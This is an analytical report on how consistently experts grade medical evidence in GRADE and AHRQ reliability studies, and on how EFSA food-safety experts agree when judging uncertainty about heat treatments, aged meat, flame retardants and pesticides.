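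This is the highest agreement in any of the studies, and the least informative about human judgment. Both raters saw the same suggested answer before rating, so they agreed whenever both accepted it. The material was also easy, because 292 of the 374 comparisons had only one study and so no inconsistency between studies to judge. In the comparisons with more than one study, the raters' final consensus still matched the program's overall rating 96% of the time, but those raters had also seen the suggestion.

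In *Paper 2*, a companion article on indirect comparisons, Kamso and colleagues (2026) report that reviewers accepted all 1447 automated ratings for imprecision but rejected some for intransitivity, which concerns whether the trials on either side of an indirect comparison are similar enough to combine. The program based its intransitivity ratings on the two direct comparisons that contributed most to the estimate, and the reviewers disagreed with the ratings when even those two contributed little. Although the reviewers did reject some ratings, a fair measure of their reliability would require them to rate the evidence before seeing the program's ratings.

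Raters agree less when nobody has organized the evidence for them beforehand. Hartling and colleagues found much less agreement between two reviewers who graded the evidence in their own team's reviews. *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence* (2013) reports highly variable agreement on complex bodies of evidence, especially those that combine randomized trials with observational studies.

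## Why do experienced reviewers grade the same evidence differently?

Experienced reviewers disagree partly because they judge the separate domains differently, and partly because they combine domain scores into one grade differently. The best evidence on both comes from a test for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which pays a network of research centers to review medical evidence. Reviewers in that test agreed on the overall grade far less than those in the GRADE studies described so far, although much of the gap comes from how the researchers measured agreement.

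### Twenty-two reviewers and ten exercises

For *Reliability Testing of the AHRQ EPC Approach to Grading the Strength of Evidence*, Berkman, Lohr and colleagues (2012) recruited 20 reviewers from nine of the agency's centers and two from the agency itself. The researchers wrote ten exercises using data from two published reviews. Five compared the antidepressants fluoxetine and paroxetine, and the other five compared newer biologic drugs for rheumatoid arthritis with older oral drugs. For each exercise, reviewers received a table showing the design, size, quality rating and results of every study. All ten exercises included randomized trials, six also included observational studies, and only one included a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies.

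Each reviewer graded the evidence alone, and then the reviewers settled any differences in 11 pairs, usually with a colleague from the same center. Berkman and colleagues supplied the agency's written guidance but no training, because they wanted to see how the centers already worked.

Owens, Lohr and colleagues (2010) set out the agency's method in *Grading the Strength of a Body of Evidence When Comparing Medical Interventions* and call it conceptually similar to GRADE. Reviewers score risk of bias, consistency, directness and precision, then grade the evidence high, moderate, low or insufficient. But the guidance did not specify how to combine the scores into a grade. A center could follow GRADE's procedure, use its own points system, or make an overall judgment, as long as it explained its reasoning.

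The table shows agreement among the 22 reviewers before they consulted their partners.

| Judgment | AC1, randomized trials | AC1, observational studies |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Risk of bias | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Consistency | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Precision | 0.23 | 0.31 |

Reviewers' agreement on the overall grade was low (AC1 = 0.20). It was almost as low (0.22) in the four exercises that contained only trials, so mixing study designs cannot be the main reason for the disagreement.

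Berkman and colleagues also published the percentage of reviewers who chose each grade. From these percentages, we can calculate that two reviewers picked at random would have given the same grade 39% of the time, grades one level apart 48% of the time, and grades two or three levels apart 13% of the time.

On average, only about 20% of the reviewers said the overall grade was difficult or very difficult to assign, and agreement was no lower on the exercises that more of them found difficult.

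### Disagreement about the domains

The two highest figures in the table are high largely because the material was easy to grade. The original review teams had rated every trial "fair", and in each exercise between 73% and 91% of the reviewers translated this into a medium risk of bias. Directness was usually easy to score too, because every trial had compared the two treatments head to head. It was harder to score in the exercise on suicidal behavior, where the only trial had recorded suicide attempts, suicidal thoughts and scores on a scale, but not suicides. Twelve reviewers called this direct evidence and ten called it indirect.

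Kappa would have given very different results. Calculated from the same percentages, a version of kappa for many raters is about 0.09 for the directness of the trials and −0.01 for their risk of bias. The reviewers mostly gave the same answer in every exercise, so their scores are almost no evidence of whether they could tell a more biased set of trials from a less biased one. For precision, where the exercises did differ, kappa is about 0.20, close to the published AC1. Berkman and colleagues chose AC1 because kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items. That is a fair reason, but with this choice, the AC1 values of 0.73 and 0.23 reflect a difference in the exercises as well as in the difficulty of the two domains.

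Reviewers agreed least about the risk of bias in observational studies. They received a quality rating for each study but no explanation of what it took into account. A "fair" rating for a cohort study could mean fair compared with other cohort studies, or fair after allowing for the lack of randomization. In the exercise on suicidal behavior, which had one fair and one good observational study, six reviewers scored the risk of bias low, nine medium and seven high. Their comments show that some applied rules of their own. One reviewer never scored observational evidence better than medium. Another thought that a single observational study always meant a high risk, although the guidance deals with single studies under consistency. A third took the score from the worst study.

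Reviewers disagreed about precision because many of the original articles gave only p-values. A p-value below 0.05 means that a difference as large as the one observed would be unusual if the treatments were equally good, but it does not show how large or small the true difference could plausibly be. One exercise contained a single trial of 108 older patients with two significant results, no confidence intervals and a bar graph in place of exact scores. Half of the reviewers rated the evidence precise and half rated it imprecise. Berkman and colleagues acknowledge that they could have calculated the missing intervals, and that doing so might have improved agreement. Reviewers who write their own reports can often calculate missing intervals too.

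Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. Reviewers sometimes scored a concern about consistency under risk of bias, or a concern about directness under consistency. Such a mistake can lower agreement on two domains, because the reviewer then differs from colleagues on both.

### Identical scores, different grades

The nausea exercise separates disagreement about the domains from disagreement about how to combine them. It covered five trials with 689 patients in total. More patients felt sick on paroxetine in four trials and on fluoxetine in the fifth, but no difference was statistically significant. After discussion, all 11 pairs scored the evidence as direct. The table gives their other scores and their grades. The last column shows the grade each pair would have reached by starting at high and subtracting one level for each fault, counting a medium risk of bias as one fault.

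| Pairs | Risk of bias | Consistency | Precision | Grade given | One level off per fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Consistent | Precise | High | High |
| 1 | Low | Consistent | Imprecise | High | Moderate |
| 3 | Medium | Consistent | Precise | Moderate | Moderate |
| 3 | Medium | Consistent | Imprecise | Moderate | Low |
| 1 | Medium | Consistent | Imprecise | Low | Low |
| 1 | Medium | Consistent | Imprecise | Insufficient | Low |
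| 1 | Medium | Inconsistent | Imprecise | Insufficient | Very low |

Five pairs of reviewers gave identical domain scores: medium risk of bias, consistent, direct and imprecise. Three of the pairs graded the evidence moderate, one low and one insufficient. The difference must come from how much weight they gave to imprecision, or from something they considered outside the domains. None of them broke a rule, because the guidance left the choice to them.

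The table also shows the opposite pattern, where pairs agreed on the grade but disagreed about the evidence. Six pairs graded the evidence moderate, but only three of them considered it precise.

A fixed rule for combining the scores would have given the five pairs the same grade, but would not have raised agreement overall. In the 55 possible comparisons between the 11 pairs, the grades matched in 17. Under the rule in the last column, they would have matched in 16. The rule stops pairs from combining the same scores differently, but it also gives them different grades whenever they disagree about precision. Under their own looser methods, pairs that disagreed about precision sometimes still gave the same grade.

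A fixed rule would have helped more in an exercise on rheumatoid arthritis. The outcome was ACR70, an improvement of at least 70% on a standard set of measures, and the evidence came from five trials and one observational study. One pair of reviewers graded it high, two moderate, six low and two insufficient. The pair that chose high had scored the trials as inconsistent and imprecise, while both pairs that chose insufficient had scored them as consistent. Three pairs gave identical scores on every domain, yet one chose moderate, one low and one insufficient. The grades again matched in 17 of 55 comparisons between pairs. If the pairs had applied the one-level rule to their scores for the trials, the grades would have matched in 25.

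Berkman and colleagues chose these two exercises because agreement was poor, so the examples may exaggerate the problem. But the pattern held across all ten exercises. For each domain examined, reviewers who gave the most common score were not significantly more likely to give the most common overall grade.

Reviewers differed partly because they were not all grading the same claim. Neither exercise showed a clear difference between the treatments. A reviewer could grade the claim that the drugs cause about the same amount of nausea, and be fairly confident of it, or could decide that the trials had failed to establish anything. Reviewers' comments indicate that those who gave higher grades were confident that the evidence showed no difference. The guidance offered little help because it was written mainly for reviews that find one treatment better than another. Core GRADE addresses this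 problem directly by requiring raters to choose a threshold or range before they rate the evidence.

Reviewers who scored the observational studies as having a low risk of bias had almost seven times the odds, compared with those who scored the risk as high, of grading the evidence insufficient rather than moderate or high. Berkman and colleagues suggest this happened because a good observational study contradicted the trials in two exercises. A reviewer who trusted that study could no longer draw a conclusion, while one who dismissed it could rely on the trials alone.

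The centers also used different grading methods. Eight of the 11 pairs described how they graded. One pair allowed a high grade only when every domain had a perfect score, while others relied on GRADE, the agency's guidance or their center's own method. In two pairs, the partners used different methods.

Software can make reviewers combine scores in the same way, but the resulting grades may still differ from those reached by hand. *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence from Research Synthesis* tested a tool called SAQAT, in which two reviewers assessed the domains and a statistical model generated the grade. The reviewers' agreement was substantial for the overall grade and at least substantial for all five domains. However, agreement between the model's grades and ordinary GRADE assessments was only slight, and rose to fair after the researchers changed some of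 the model's assumptions.

The agency revised its guidance after the test. In *Grading the strength of a body of evidence when assessing health care interventions* (2015), Berkman, Lohr and colleagues concluded that no single approach suits all reviews. They asked for more consistent reporting, and left for later work the questions of how to weight domains and how to combine trials with observational studies.

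### Three reviews from one center

The AHRQ exercises were artificial, and most of the reviewers did not know how the original teams had judged the studies. But agreement was no more reassuring when Hartling and colleagues, at the University of Alberta, graded three reviews from their own center, which should have been easier. Two reviewers graded each review separately. The table gives percentage agreement where kappa was uninformative.

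| Judgment | Bronchiolitis in infants | Shoulder tendon tears | Pain after hip fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of assessments | 51 | 24 | 36 |
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Directness | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall grade | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 |

Agreement on precision varies least across the reviews, with a kappa near 0.2 in each. The AHRQ reviewers' scores also give a kappa of about 0.2 when converted. But the two studies are not fully independent, because Lisa Hartling and Donna Dryden, who graded the shoulder review together, were also among Berkman's 22 reviewers.

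Hartling and colleagues trace much of the trouble with precision to the lack of an agreed decision threshold, the smallest effect that would change what a doctor does. Review teams did not normally set one in advance, and some fields had no accepted figure. Without a meta-analysis, the reviewers also lacked one combined confidence interval to compare with a threshold. Sometimes they had several intervals instead, because some trials had measured pain on a scale and others had counted the patients in pain. The reviewers then used minimum numbers of patients or events from the GRADE handbook, but were unsure whether those numbers applied to a finding of no effect.

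Reviewers in 2012 lacked a shared idea of how much evidence is enough, and the judges in GRADE's 2005 pilot had the same difficulty. After discussion, Atkins and colleagues still disagreed on five outcomes, in three cases over whether the data were sparse.

Agreement on consistency was better in two of the three reviews, probably because the reviewers could use I², a statistic for how much of the variation between studies exceeds what chance would produce. They generally called results inconsistent when I² was above 50% and consistent when it was below 20%. They did not always follow these cut-offs, and values in between required judgment. Without a meta-analysis, they compared the size, direction and significance of the effects by eye, and disagreed more.

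Reviewers found risk of bias harder to judge when the evidence included non-randomized studies. They could carry over ratings for trials from a standard checklist, but cohort studies were scored from 0 to 9 on a different scale, with no rule for dividing the scores into low, medium and high. Reviewers also questioned whether all non-randomized studies should start from the same level, since a prospective study that adjusts for differences between patients is less prone to bias than a simple before-and-after comparison.

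Reviewers also disagreed about the bottom of the grading scale. Some thought even one study justified a rating of low, and that "very low" should apply only when there was no evidence at all. Others used "very low" for very weak evidence, as GRADE intends. The agency's lowest grade, "insufficient", can cause the same confusion because its definition covers both missing evidence and evidence too poor to support an estimate. In the AHRQ test, about a third of disagreements between individual reviewers were between low and insufficient. A clearer definition might prevent many of these without changing anyone's view of a study.

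Hartling and colleagues were also uneasy about grades the reviewers agreed on. In the bronchiolitis review, some evidence came from the largest trial in the field, which was well designed and large enough to detect the effects of interest. The reviewers graded this evidence low because a single trial cannot show consistency and the confidence interval just crossed the line of no effect. Some of the shoulder evidence, which came mostly from weak non-randomized studies, received the same or a higher grade.

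### Does experience help?

In the AHRQ test, more experienced reviewers tended to agree more on the domain scores but less on the overall grade. Reviewers who had worked on at least ten reviews agreed more than the others on six of the eight domain scores, but they gave the most popular overall grade only 50% of the time, compared with 61% for the others. Reviewers who had graded evidence at least five times agreed more than the rest on only four of the eight domain scores, and they gave the most popular overall grade 46% of the time, compared with 59% for the rest.

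Berkman and colleagues suggest that experienced reviewers know the guidance better, and so make fewer mistakes on the domains, but have also developed firm personal habits for combining the scores. The nausea exercise fits this explanation but is too small to establish it. Only seven of the 21 reviewers who reported their grading experience were in the more experienced group, and almost none of the differences were statistically significant. The other 14, who had graded evidence fewer than five times, also had more influence on which answer was the most popular, so the measure favors them.

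The results give no reason to expect that experience alone will make reviewers agree on the final grade. In the experiment by Mustafa and colleagues, working group members agreed with each other only slightly more than students did.

### Why did other studies find higher agreement?

An AC1 of 0.20 is not directly comparable with the 0.66 and 0.72 that Mustafa and colleagues reported for GRADE. Unweighted AC1 measures agreement between individual raters and gives no credit for near misses. The GRADE figures probably describe the average of two raters, on a measure that does give such credit. A more comparable figure for the overall grades in the AHRQ test can be calculated from its percentages, by numbering the four grades from 1 to 4 and computing an intraclass correlation.

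| Coefficient for the overall grades in the AHRQ test | Value |
|---|---|
| Kappa for many raters | 0.12 |
| AC1 (published) | 0.20 |
| Intraclass correlation, one reviewer | 0.35 |
| Intraclass correlation, average of two reviewers | 0.52 |

So the fairest comparison is between 0.52 in the AHRQ test and 0.66 or 0.72 with GRADE or, for a single rater, between 0.35 and roughly 0.5. This comparison removes more than half of the apparent gap, so that part doesn't reflect a difference in how the reviewers behaved. The estimate of 0.35 is also rough because it comes from only ten exercises, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.7. The true difference between the two groups of raters could be large or nonexistent.

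If the difference is real, preparation is a likely cause. Mustafa's raters and the blood-bank panel that Kumar and colleagues studied had some training first, whereas Berkman's reviewers had only the written guidance and Hartling's had no formal training in GRADE. In support of this explanation, Dorneles, Stein and colleagues found that agreement among Brazilian researchers rose after an online GRADE course. The raters in the GRADE studies also had one procedure for reaching a grade, while the AHRQ reviewers could choose their own.

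Berkman and colleagues put more emphasis on the evidence itself. In the journal version of their study, *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence* (2013), they conclude that existing instructions may be sufficient when a meta-analysis summarizes the trials, but that reviewers agree less when they must rely on their own reading of the results. The blood-bank panel had pooled results, and its members agreed well on the quality of the evidence. Hartling's account of precision and consistency also fits this explanation.

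But the AHRQ test gives this view little support. In its one exercise with a meta-analysis, on response to antidepressants, five reviewers graded the evidence high, 14 moderate and three low. Berkman and colleagues describe this agreement as substantial, but two reviewers picked at random would have matched only 45% of the time. They would have matched just as often on sexual side effects, an exercise the researchers had classed as challenging, with six studies, several different measures and no meta-analysis. One exercise can't settle how much a meta-analysis helps. To find out, researchers would have to give some raters the pooled result and others only the separate studies.

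The type of evidence may also explain why studies differ on which domains are hardest to rate. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* (2023), a study of Cochrane reviews, cites research in which imprecision was among the most consistently rated domains, the opposite of what Berkman and Hartling found. Cochrane reviewers pool studies where they can, so they usually have a confidence interval to judge imprecision by.

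Small studies can also get different results because of who took part. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, a review of existing reviews, one reviewer graded evidence with three different colleagues, and the kappas for the three pairs were 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00. Each of Hartling's coefficients comes from a single pair of reviewers, so some of the difference between 0.44 for bronchiolitis and 0.18 for hip fracture may be due to the reviewers rather than the evidence.

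## How closely do food-safety assessors agree about uncertainty?

Food-safety experts who judge the same evidence separately sometimes give the same probability and sometimes nearly opposite ones. In a 2023 assessment for EFSA, seven experts all put the probability that one heat treatment works at 99–100%. For another treatment, one expert answered 0–1% and two answered 99–100%. After the experts discussed their answers, EFSA published a single range for each treatment. EFSA does not regard all such differences as mistakes, which makes it harder to say what makes a judgment of uncertainty reliable.

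### Does uncertainty have a true value?

*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) explains EFSA's position that uncertainty is conditional on what the assessors know, how much time and money they have, and which question they are answering. A group that must answer an urgent request within days will usually be less certain than a group that has a year to collect data, even if neither has made an error. Uncertainty also depends on who the assessors are. Even for routine sampling error, two statisticians may prefer different models. A stated probability describes what the assessors knew and believed when they gave it, and it can't be checked against a correct figure.

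On this view, experts in the same group may legitimately give different probabilities, as may separate groups. Benford and colleagues treat any difference that remains after discussion as part of the group's collective uncertainty, which decision-makers should hear about. Members of an EFSA panel who still disagree with the majority can publish a minority opinion. When EFSA and another European or national body reach different conclusions, Article 30 of the EU's food regulation sets out how to resolve or clarify the difference.

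Reliability coefficients fit this view badly because they count every difference between raters as error. If one expert has spent years in rendering plants and another has never visited one, part of the difference between their probabilities reflects knowledge. Other differences are unwanted, such as those that arise when experts overlook a table or interpret the question differently. EFSA helps to prevent differing interpretations by requiring well-defined questions. Benford and colleagues also prefer numbers to words, partly because two experts can agree on a phrase such as "moderate uncertainty" while holding quite different views. Switching from words to numbers may therefore lower measured agreement even when the experts' opinions have not changed.

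Experts can also agree perfectly and still be uncertain, for example if seven experts all answer 33–66%. Benford and colleagues warn against using agreement alone as a measure of certainty, because consulting more experts can raise issues that nobody had considered and leave everyone less sure.

EFSA's reasoning gives grounds to expect that two competent panels with the same file will give similar, though not necessarily identical, answers. If they also share a question and deadline, most of the conditions on which uncertainty depends are the same, and only the assessors differ. If one panel then answers 5% and the other 95%, the published figure depends mostly on whom EFSA invited. Decision-makers could find that difference useful, but they won't see it if only one panel has assessed the file.

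EFSA's method for reaching consensus is another reason to expect similar answers from different panels. In several elicitations, the facilitator told the experts to decide what a rational impartial observer would conclude after seeing the evidence and their individual judgments and hearing their discussion, and not to average their answers or defer to one another. Two panels should end up close together because this observer has no specialty to defend. But each panel's observer hears only that panel's discussion, so the two observers will hear different arguments if only one panel has a member who knows how heat affects the bacterium that causes botulism. In 2023, an argument about botulism changed a group's answer.

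### Seven experts and nine heat treatments

Rendering plants heat leftover parts of slaughtered pigs to make a protein meal. Since 2021, EU rules have allowed farmers to feed this meal to poultry, but only if the plant has sterilized it under pressure. Most plants use other heat treatments, which are legal for pet food and fertilizer. Their trade association asked the European Commission to revise the standards, and the Commission asked EFSA how well those treatments kill pathogens.

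Koutsoumanis, Allende and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment on the efficacy of methods 2 to 5 and method 7*, concentrated on *Clostridium perfringens*, a food-poisoning bacterium whose spores survive heat better than the other organisms they considered. The target was for no more than one spore in 100,000 to survive. Experts estimated the probability that a treatment, properly carried out, reaches this target in more than 99% of cases. The "99% of cases" allows for variation between batches, and the probability expresses the experts' uncertainty.

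Six of the seven experts belonged to the working group that was writing the assessment, and the seventh was an EFSA scientist who supported it. After training in probability and in EFSA's approximate probability scale, they had a week to fill in a spreadsheet without discussing their answers. They all used the same draft, which contained laboratory data on the spores and results from a statistical model of how quickly heat kills them. Their answers were not fully independent, because most of the experts had written the draft together. One expert had also run the model and warned of a possible bias as a result.

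The table shows the individual ranges that appear in the text of the assessment. The others appear only in charts.

| Treatment | Individual ranges in the text | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Method 2: 125 minutes, up to 120°C | Seven at 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Method 3: 95 minutes, up to 120°C | Two at 95–99%, five at 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Method 4: 16 minutes, up to 130°C | 0–5%, 10–33%, 50–100%, 95–100%, two at 99–100% | 66–100% |
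| Method 5: 120 minutes, up to 100°C | 1–33%, two at 66–90%, two at 95–99% | 80–99% |
| Method 7: 14 minutes at 80°C | Four at 0–1%, one at 10–33% | 0–5% |
| Method 7: 90 minutes at 95°C | 10–33%, 33–66%, 50–100%, 66–90% | 25–75% |
| Method 7: 56 minutes at 115°C | Two at 95–99%, one at 95–100%, two at 99–100% | 98–100% |
| Method 7: 10 minutes at 125°C | 0–1%, 0–5%, 33–66%, 95–99%, two at 99–100% | 66–100% |
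| Method 7: 5 minutes at 133°C | None | 66–100% |

The experts agreed best when the heat was plainly sufficient or plainly insufficient, and disagreed widely in between. For method 4, the text gives six of the seven ranges. The four highest all overlap one another, but the two lowest, 0–5% and 10–33%, overlap neither each other nor any of the other four, so nine of the 15 possible pairs do not overlap. Agreement was even worse for ten minutes at 125°C, where only two of the 15 pairs overlap, not counting ranges that meet only at an endpoint.

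Counting overlaps is a crude measure of agreement. For method 3, every expert answered 95% or more, but only 11 of the 21 pairs overlap because 95–99% and 99–100% meet only at the endpoint. Vague answers also raise the count, since an expert who answered 0–100% to every question would overlap with everybody. A better measure would account for both the distance between two ranges and their widths.

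### Why the experts disagreed

Much of the disagreement arose because method 4 reaches 130°C, but the laboratory data on the spores went no higher than 105°C and the main version of the model did not extrapolate beyond that. The estimated probability that method 4 meets the target was about 18% in the experts' draft and 6.6% in the published summary. Both figures probably understate the effect of the heat, and the experts had to decide how much to allow for this.

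Expert A, who answered 0–5%, and expert F, who answered 10–33%, relied mainly on the model's output. Expert B looked at a version of the model that did extrapolate to higher temperatures, and answered 99–100%. Expert C also answered 99–100%, but based this on how heat affects *Clostridium botulinum*, the cause of botulism. Health authorities accept that three minutes at 121.1°C leaves only one in a trillion of its spores alive. Expert C estimated that method 4 delivers the equivalent of more than 27 minutes, and argued that botulism spores are more heat-resistant than the others, so a treatment that destroyed them would destroy the others as well. Expert G reasoned similarly and answered 95–100%.

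The experts therefore had the same file but brought different knowledge to it. When they met, expert A asked whether they should use the evidence on botulism, and said that doing so would make success very likely. Expert E wanted the published assessment to explain why that evidence applied. This supports EFSA's view that experts can differ because of what they know and not just because of error. It also shows how two competent panels could reach different conclusions, since a panel without experts C and G might have stayed much closer to the model.

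### How reliable were the separate answers?

Koutsoumanis and colleagues describe the agreement in words, such as "good" or "large", and calculate no coefficient. Their text gives enough information to work out every range from five of the experts (A, B, C, F and G) for five treatments (methods 2 to 5 and ten minutes at 125°C). If we use the midpoint of each range as the expert's answer, a rough estimate of the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement is 0.15, meaning that only about 15% of the variation in the answers comes from differences among the treatments.

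The coefficient depends heavily on which treatments are included. At least three of these five experts answered 0–1% for a sixth treatment, 14 minutes at 80°C. If all five had done so, including it would raise the coefficient from 0.15 to 0.53 without any change in their other answers. The experts did not agree that any of the first five treatments would fail, so those treatments differed too little for the coefficient to be high. Both figures are very imprecise because they involve so few experts and treatments, and neither measures the reliability of EFSA's experts in general.

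The experts also differed systematically. Averaged over the five treatments, the midpoints were between 95% and 99% for experts B, C and G, but 60% for F and 44% for A. A and F also gave the lowest ranges for 90 minutes at 95°C. An expert's general attitude to the model affected several answers, so the nine treatments were not independent tests of agreement.

### From separate answers to one range

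Agreement between panels would also depend on how each group combines its members' answers into one range. On method 4, expert B was willing to widen 99–100% to 95–100%. Expert E proposed 50–100%, and expert F, who had started at 10–33%, accepted. The facilitator then suggested 66% as the lower limit, and the group agreed on 66–100%, but another facilitator might have left the lower limit at 50%.

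The experts had instructions not to compromise, but some of their results look like compromises. For 90 minutes at 95°C, the four individual answers in the text range from 10–33% to 66–90%. Expert F suggested 33–66%. The facilitator questioned the upper limit because the model gave a probability of 68%. After a proposal to raise the limit to 80%, expert C offered 25–75%, which overlaps all four individual answers, and the group accepted it.

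The EFSA experts' range of 25–75% is also so wide that a second panel's range would probably overlap with it whatever that panel thought. If one panel answered 10–30% and another answered 70–90%, both ranges would overlap with EFSA's but not with each other. A test of between-panel agreement based only on overlap would count both panels as agreeing with EFSA's experts.

How a facilitator opens the discussion may also affect the result. *Inactivation of indicator microorganisms and biological hazards* (Koutsoumanis, Allende and colleagues, 2021) used a slightly different procedure for animal by-products that manufacturers can turn into fertilizer, such as wool, feathers and ash. Eight experts had nearly five weeks to judge 52 combinations of material, treatment and organism separately. For each combination, the facilitator averaged the experts' median estimates, proposed the standard range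 containing that average, and avoided debate about individual opinions. In 2023, by contrast, the facilitator showed the group all the ranges and invited the experts with the most unusual answers to explain them.

The 2021 procedure would have given the experts a different starting point for ten minutes at 125°C. The midpoints of the six ranges in the text average 58%. Whatever the seventh expert answered, the average for all seven would be between 50% and 64%, so the facilitator would have proposed 33–66%. In 2023 the facilitator proposed 66–100% because the same arguments applied as for method 4, for which the group had already accepted that range. The group agreed, including the two experts who had answered 0–5% and 0–1%. The group might have reached 66–100% from either starting point, but people tend to stay close to the first number they hear, so two panels whose experts gave the same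 individual answers could still publish different ranges.

### What a published consensus leaves out

The 2021 group gave narrow ranges where the evidence was strong and wide ranges where it was weak. It was 99–100% certain that incineration at 850°C for more than two seconds would kill enough of every organism it considered. The hardest organism to kill with alkali was *Ascaris*, a parasitic worm with resistant eggs. The group gave a probability of 10–66% that eight hours in lime would kill enough of its eggs in hides, and 1–33% that five minutes in alkali would kill enough of them in wool. It had no data on alkaline treatments that short.

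Koutsoumanis and colleagues report that the eight experts largely agreed on some combinations and largely disagreed on others. The text gives only the consensus ranges, and the experts' individual ranges appear as bars in a chart. Measuring those bars would give an agreement coefficient based on 52 combinations, which would be far more informative than an estimate from five or six treatments, but less informative than one from 52 unrelated questions, because each treatment appears three or four times with different organisms. The experts also had little time to resolve their differences, since they held their consensus meeting on a single day. Eight hours would have allowed about nine minutes for each combination.

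*Microbiological safety of aged meat* (Koutsoumanis, Allende and colleagues, 2023) reports only the ranges of certainty that a working group agreed on, not its members' individual judgments. Butchers age meat by storing it cold for weeks to make it more tender, which can give bacteria time to grow. Five members of the group separately judged how certain they were that each of five statements was correct, then met to agree on a range for each. One statement was that *Listeria*, a bacterium that can cause serious infections, would grow no more on beef aged in dry air for 35 days at 3°C than it might on ordinary fresh beef. The group was 80–95% certain of this statement and 66–90% certain of each of the other four.

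Answers this similar would make a reliability coefficient almost useless, even if a second panel repeated the exercise. If the second panel gave 66–90% for all five statements, it would match the first panel exactly on four and come close on the fifth, but the intraclass correlation between the two panels, calculated from midpoints, would be zero. The statements, like the first five heat treatments, differ too little for the coefficient to be high. To test whether panels agree, researchers would need statements that range from very unlikely to almost certain.

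*Update of the risk assessment on emerging and novel brominated flame retardants* (Knutsen, Åkesson and colleagues, 2026) considered 27 chemicals that manufacturers use to make products harder to burn, and that can end up in food. The panel's conclusions included whether particular chemicals damage DNA and whether the amounts people eat are a health concern. The panel was 66–90% certain that exposure through food to one of the chemicals, DBDPE, raises no health concern, and at least 90% certain of every other conclusion it reported. These figures show decision-makers that the panel as a whole was confident, but not whether its members had agreed from the start.

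Panels can also disagree about whether a question can be answered. Knutsen and colleagues quantified their uncertainty only where they had enough data to draw a conclusion. They could not assess the risk from food for most of the 27 chemicals, because they lacked data on toxicity, exposure or both. A second panel might reach a conclusion on a chemical that Knutsen and colleagues had left open. Comparing the two panels' probabilities would not reveal this disagreement, because Knutsen and colleagues would have given no probability for that chemical.

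### Pesticides and the thyroid

Most of EFSA's assessments combine calculation with judgment. In one case, two institutes did the calculation separately, while a single group of experts supplied the judgment. This assessment, *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects* (Craig, Dujardin and colleagues, 2020), examined whether pesticide residues in food could together harm the thyroid gland. It expressed the risk as a margin of exposure, where a margin of 100 means roughly that people's combined exposure is one hundredth of the dose at which animal studies found no harm. National authorities had agreed to consider action if the margin fell below 100 at the 99.9th percentile of exposure, which only one person in 1000 exceeds.

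EFSA and the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment each calculated these margins for ten groups of consumers in different countries, using different software but the same data and nearly the same assumptions. For the pesticides linked to an underactive thyroid, their results were within 5% of each other in nine of the ten groups. The exception was British toddlers, for whom EFSA calculated a margin of 124 and the Dutch institute 149. Two institutes that have already agreed on the data and the model can get very similar results.

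The experts then had to judge what the calculations had left out or simplified. They listed 31 sources of uncertainty. For example, when nobody had measured how much of a pesticide survives washing or cooking, the model assumed that all of it did. The experts made their judgments in three steps.

1. Five experts, three on exposure and two on toxicology, separately estimated how much the margin would change if perfect information removed each source of uncertainty in their own field. They settled any differences by correspondence.
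2. Six experts separately estimated the combined effect of all the uncertainties in their field. Each gave the highest and lowest plausible values first, then a median, then quartiles, an order meant to reduce overconfidence and the pull of a first guess. Seven experts then met to agree on one probability distribution for exposure and one for toxicology.
3. All seven separately chose a range from the approximate probability scale for the chance that the true margin was below 100 in each group of consumers. They discussed a table showing how many of them had chosen each range, and finished the work by email.

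The third step was difficult because uncertainties about exposure and toxicity can be linked. For instance, better data might show that a different pesticide contributes most to the risk, which would change the experts' view of both exposure and toxicity. The experts struggled to judge the size of this effect, so the team ran extra simulations with links of various strengths. The experts had also made detailed estimates only for German adults, to save time and avoid fatigue, so they had to judge how well these applied to the other nine groups.

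The experts' judgments changed the results far more than the choice of software did. After their adjustments, the margins were about two to four times the calculated ones, mainly because the model's assumptions had been deliberately cautious. This mattered most for toddlers in the Netherlands, for whom both institutes had calculated a margin just above 100, with a confidence interval that extended below 90. After the adjustments, the experts were more than 85% certain that the margin was above 100 in every group of toddlers, and more than 99% certain for every group of adults.

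Craig and colleagues can therefore show that a second institute reproduces the calculation, but not that a second group of experts would make the same adjustment. Only three people gave separate estimates of the combined uncertainty about exposure. A second group could start from the same calculations and list of 31 uncertainties and repeat only the judgments, which would take much less work than repeating the whole assessment.

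## Which training and procedures raise agreement?

Training and fixed rules can make individual raters agree much more closely. Discussion increases agreement within a panel, but it does not reliably increase agreement between panels, and in one experiment it reduced it. Few studies have compared raters who received help with similar raters who did not, and several of the most useful ones examined risk of bias or grant applications instead of overall GRADE ratings.

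### Training

Raters who have learned the same definitions should make fewer mistakes like those of some reviewers in the AHRQ test, who scored a concern about consistency under risk of bias. Training helps less where the instructions leave a choice to the rater, because well-trained raters can still choose differently.

Measuring how much training raises agreement requires some raters who go without it. Mustafa and colleagues trained everyone before their experiment, and every member of the blood-bank panel heard the same lectures, so both studies measured agreement after training but not how much the training contributed. Dorneles and colleagues compared agreement before and after a course, but raters may also improve by grading evidence a second time.

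In *Effect of standardized training on the reliability of the Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool*, da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned four inexperienced raters to minimal or intensive training, two to each. The raters then assessed 56 trials of physical therapy for knee pain. Across the tool's items, kappa ranged from 0 to 0.38 between the two raters with minimal training and from 0.93 to 1 between the two with intensive training.

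That is a large difference, but each group had only two people, so part of it may reflect who they were. The intensively trained raters also agreed better with each other than with two experienced assessors, with whom kappa ranged from 0.41 to 0.90. They had learned to apply the same rules in the same way, and some of those rules evidently differed from those of the experienced assessors. Two panels trained by the same teacher may therefore agree partly because they have picked up the same habits.

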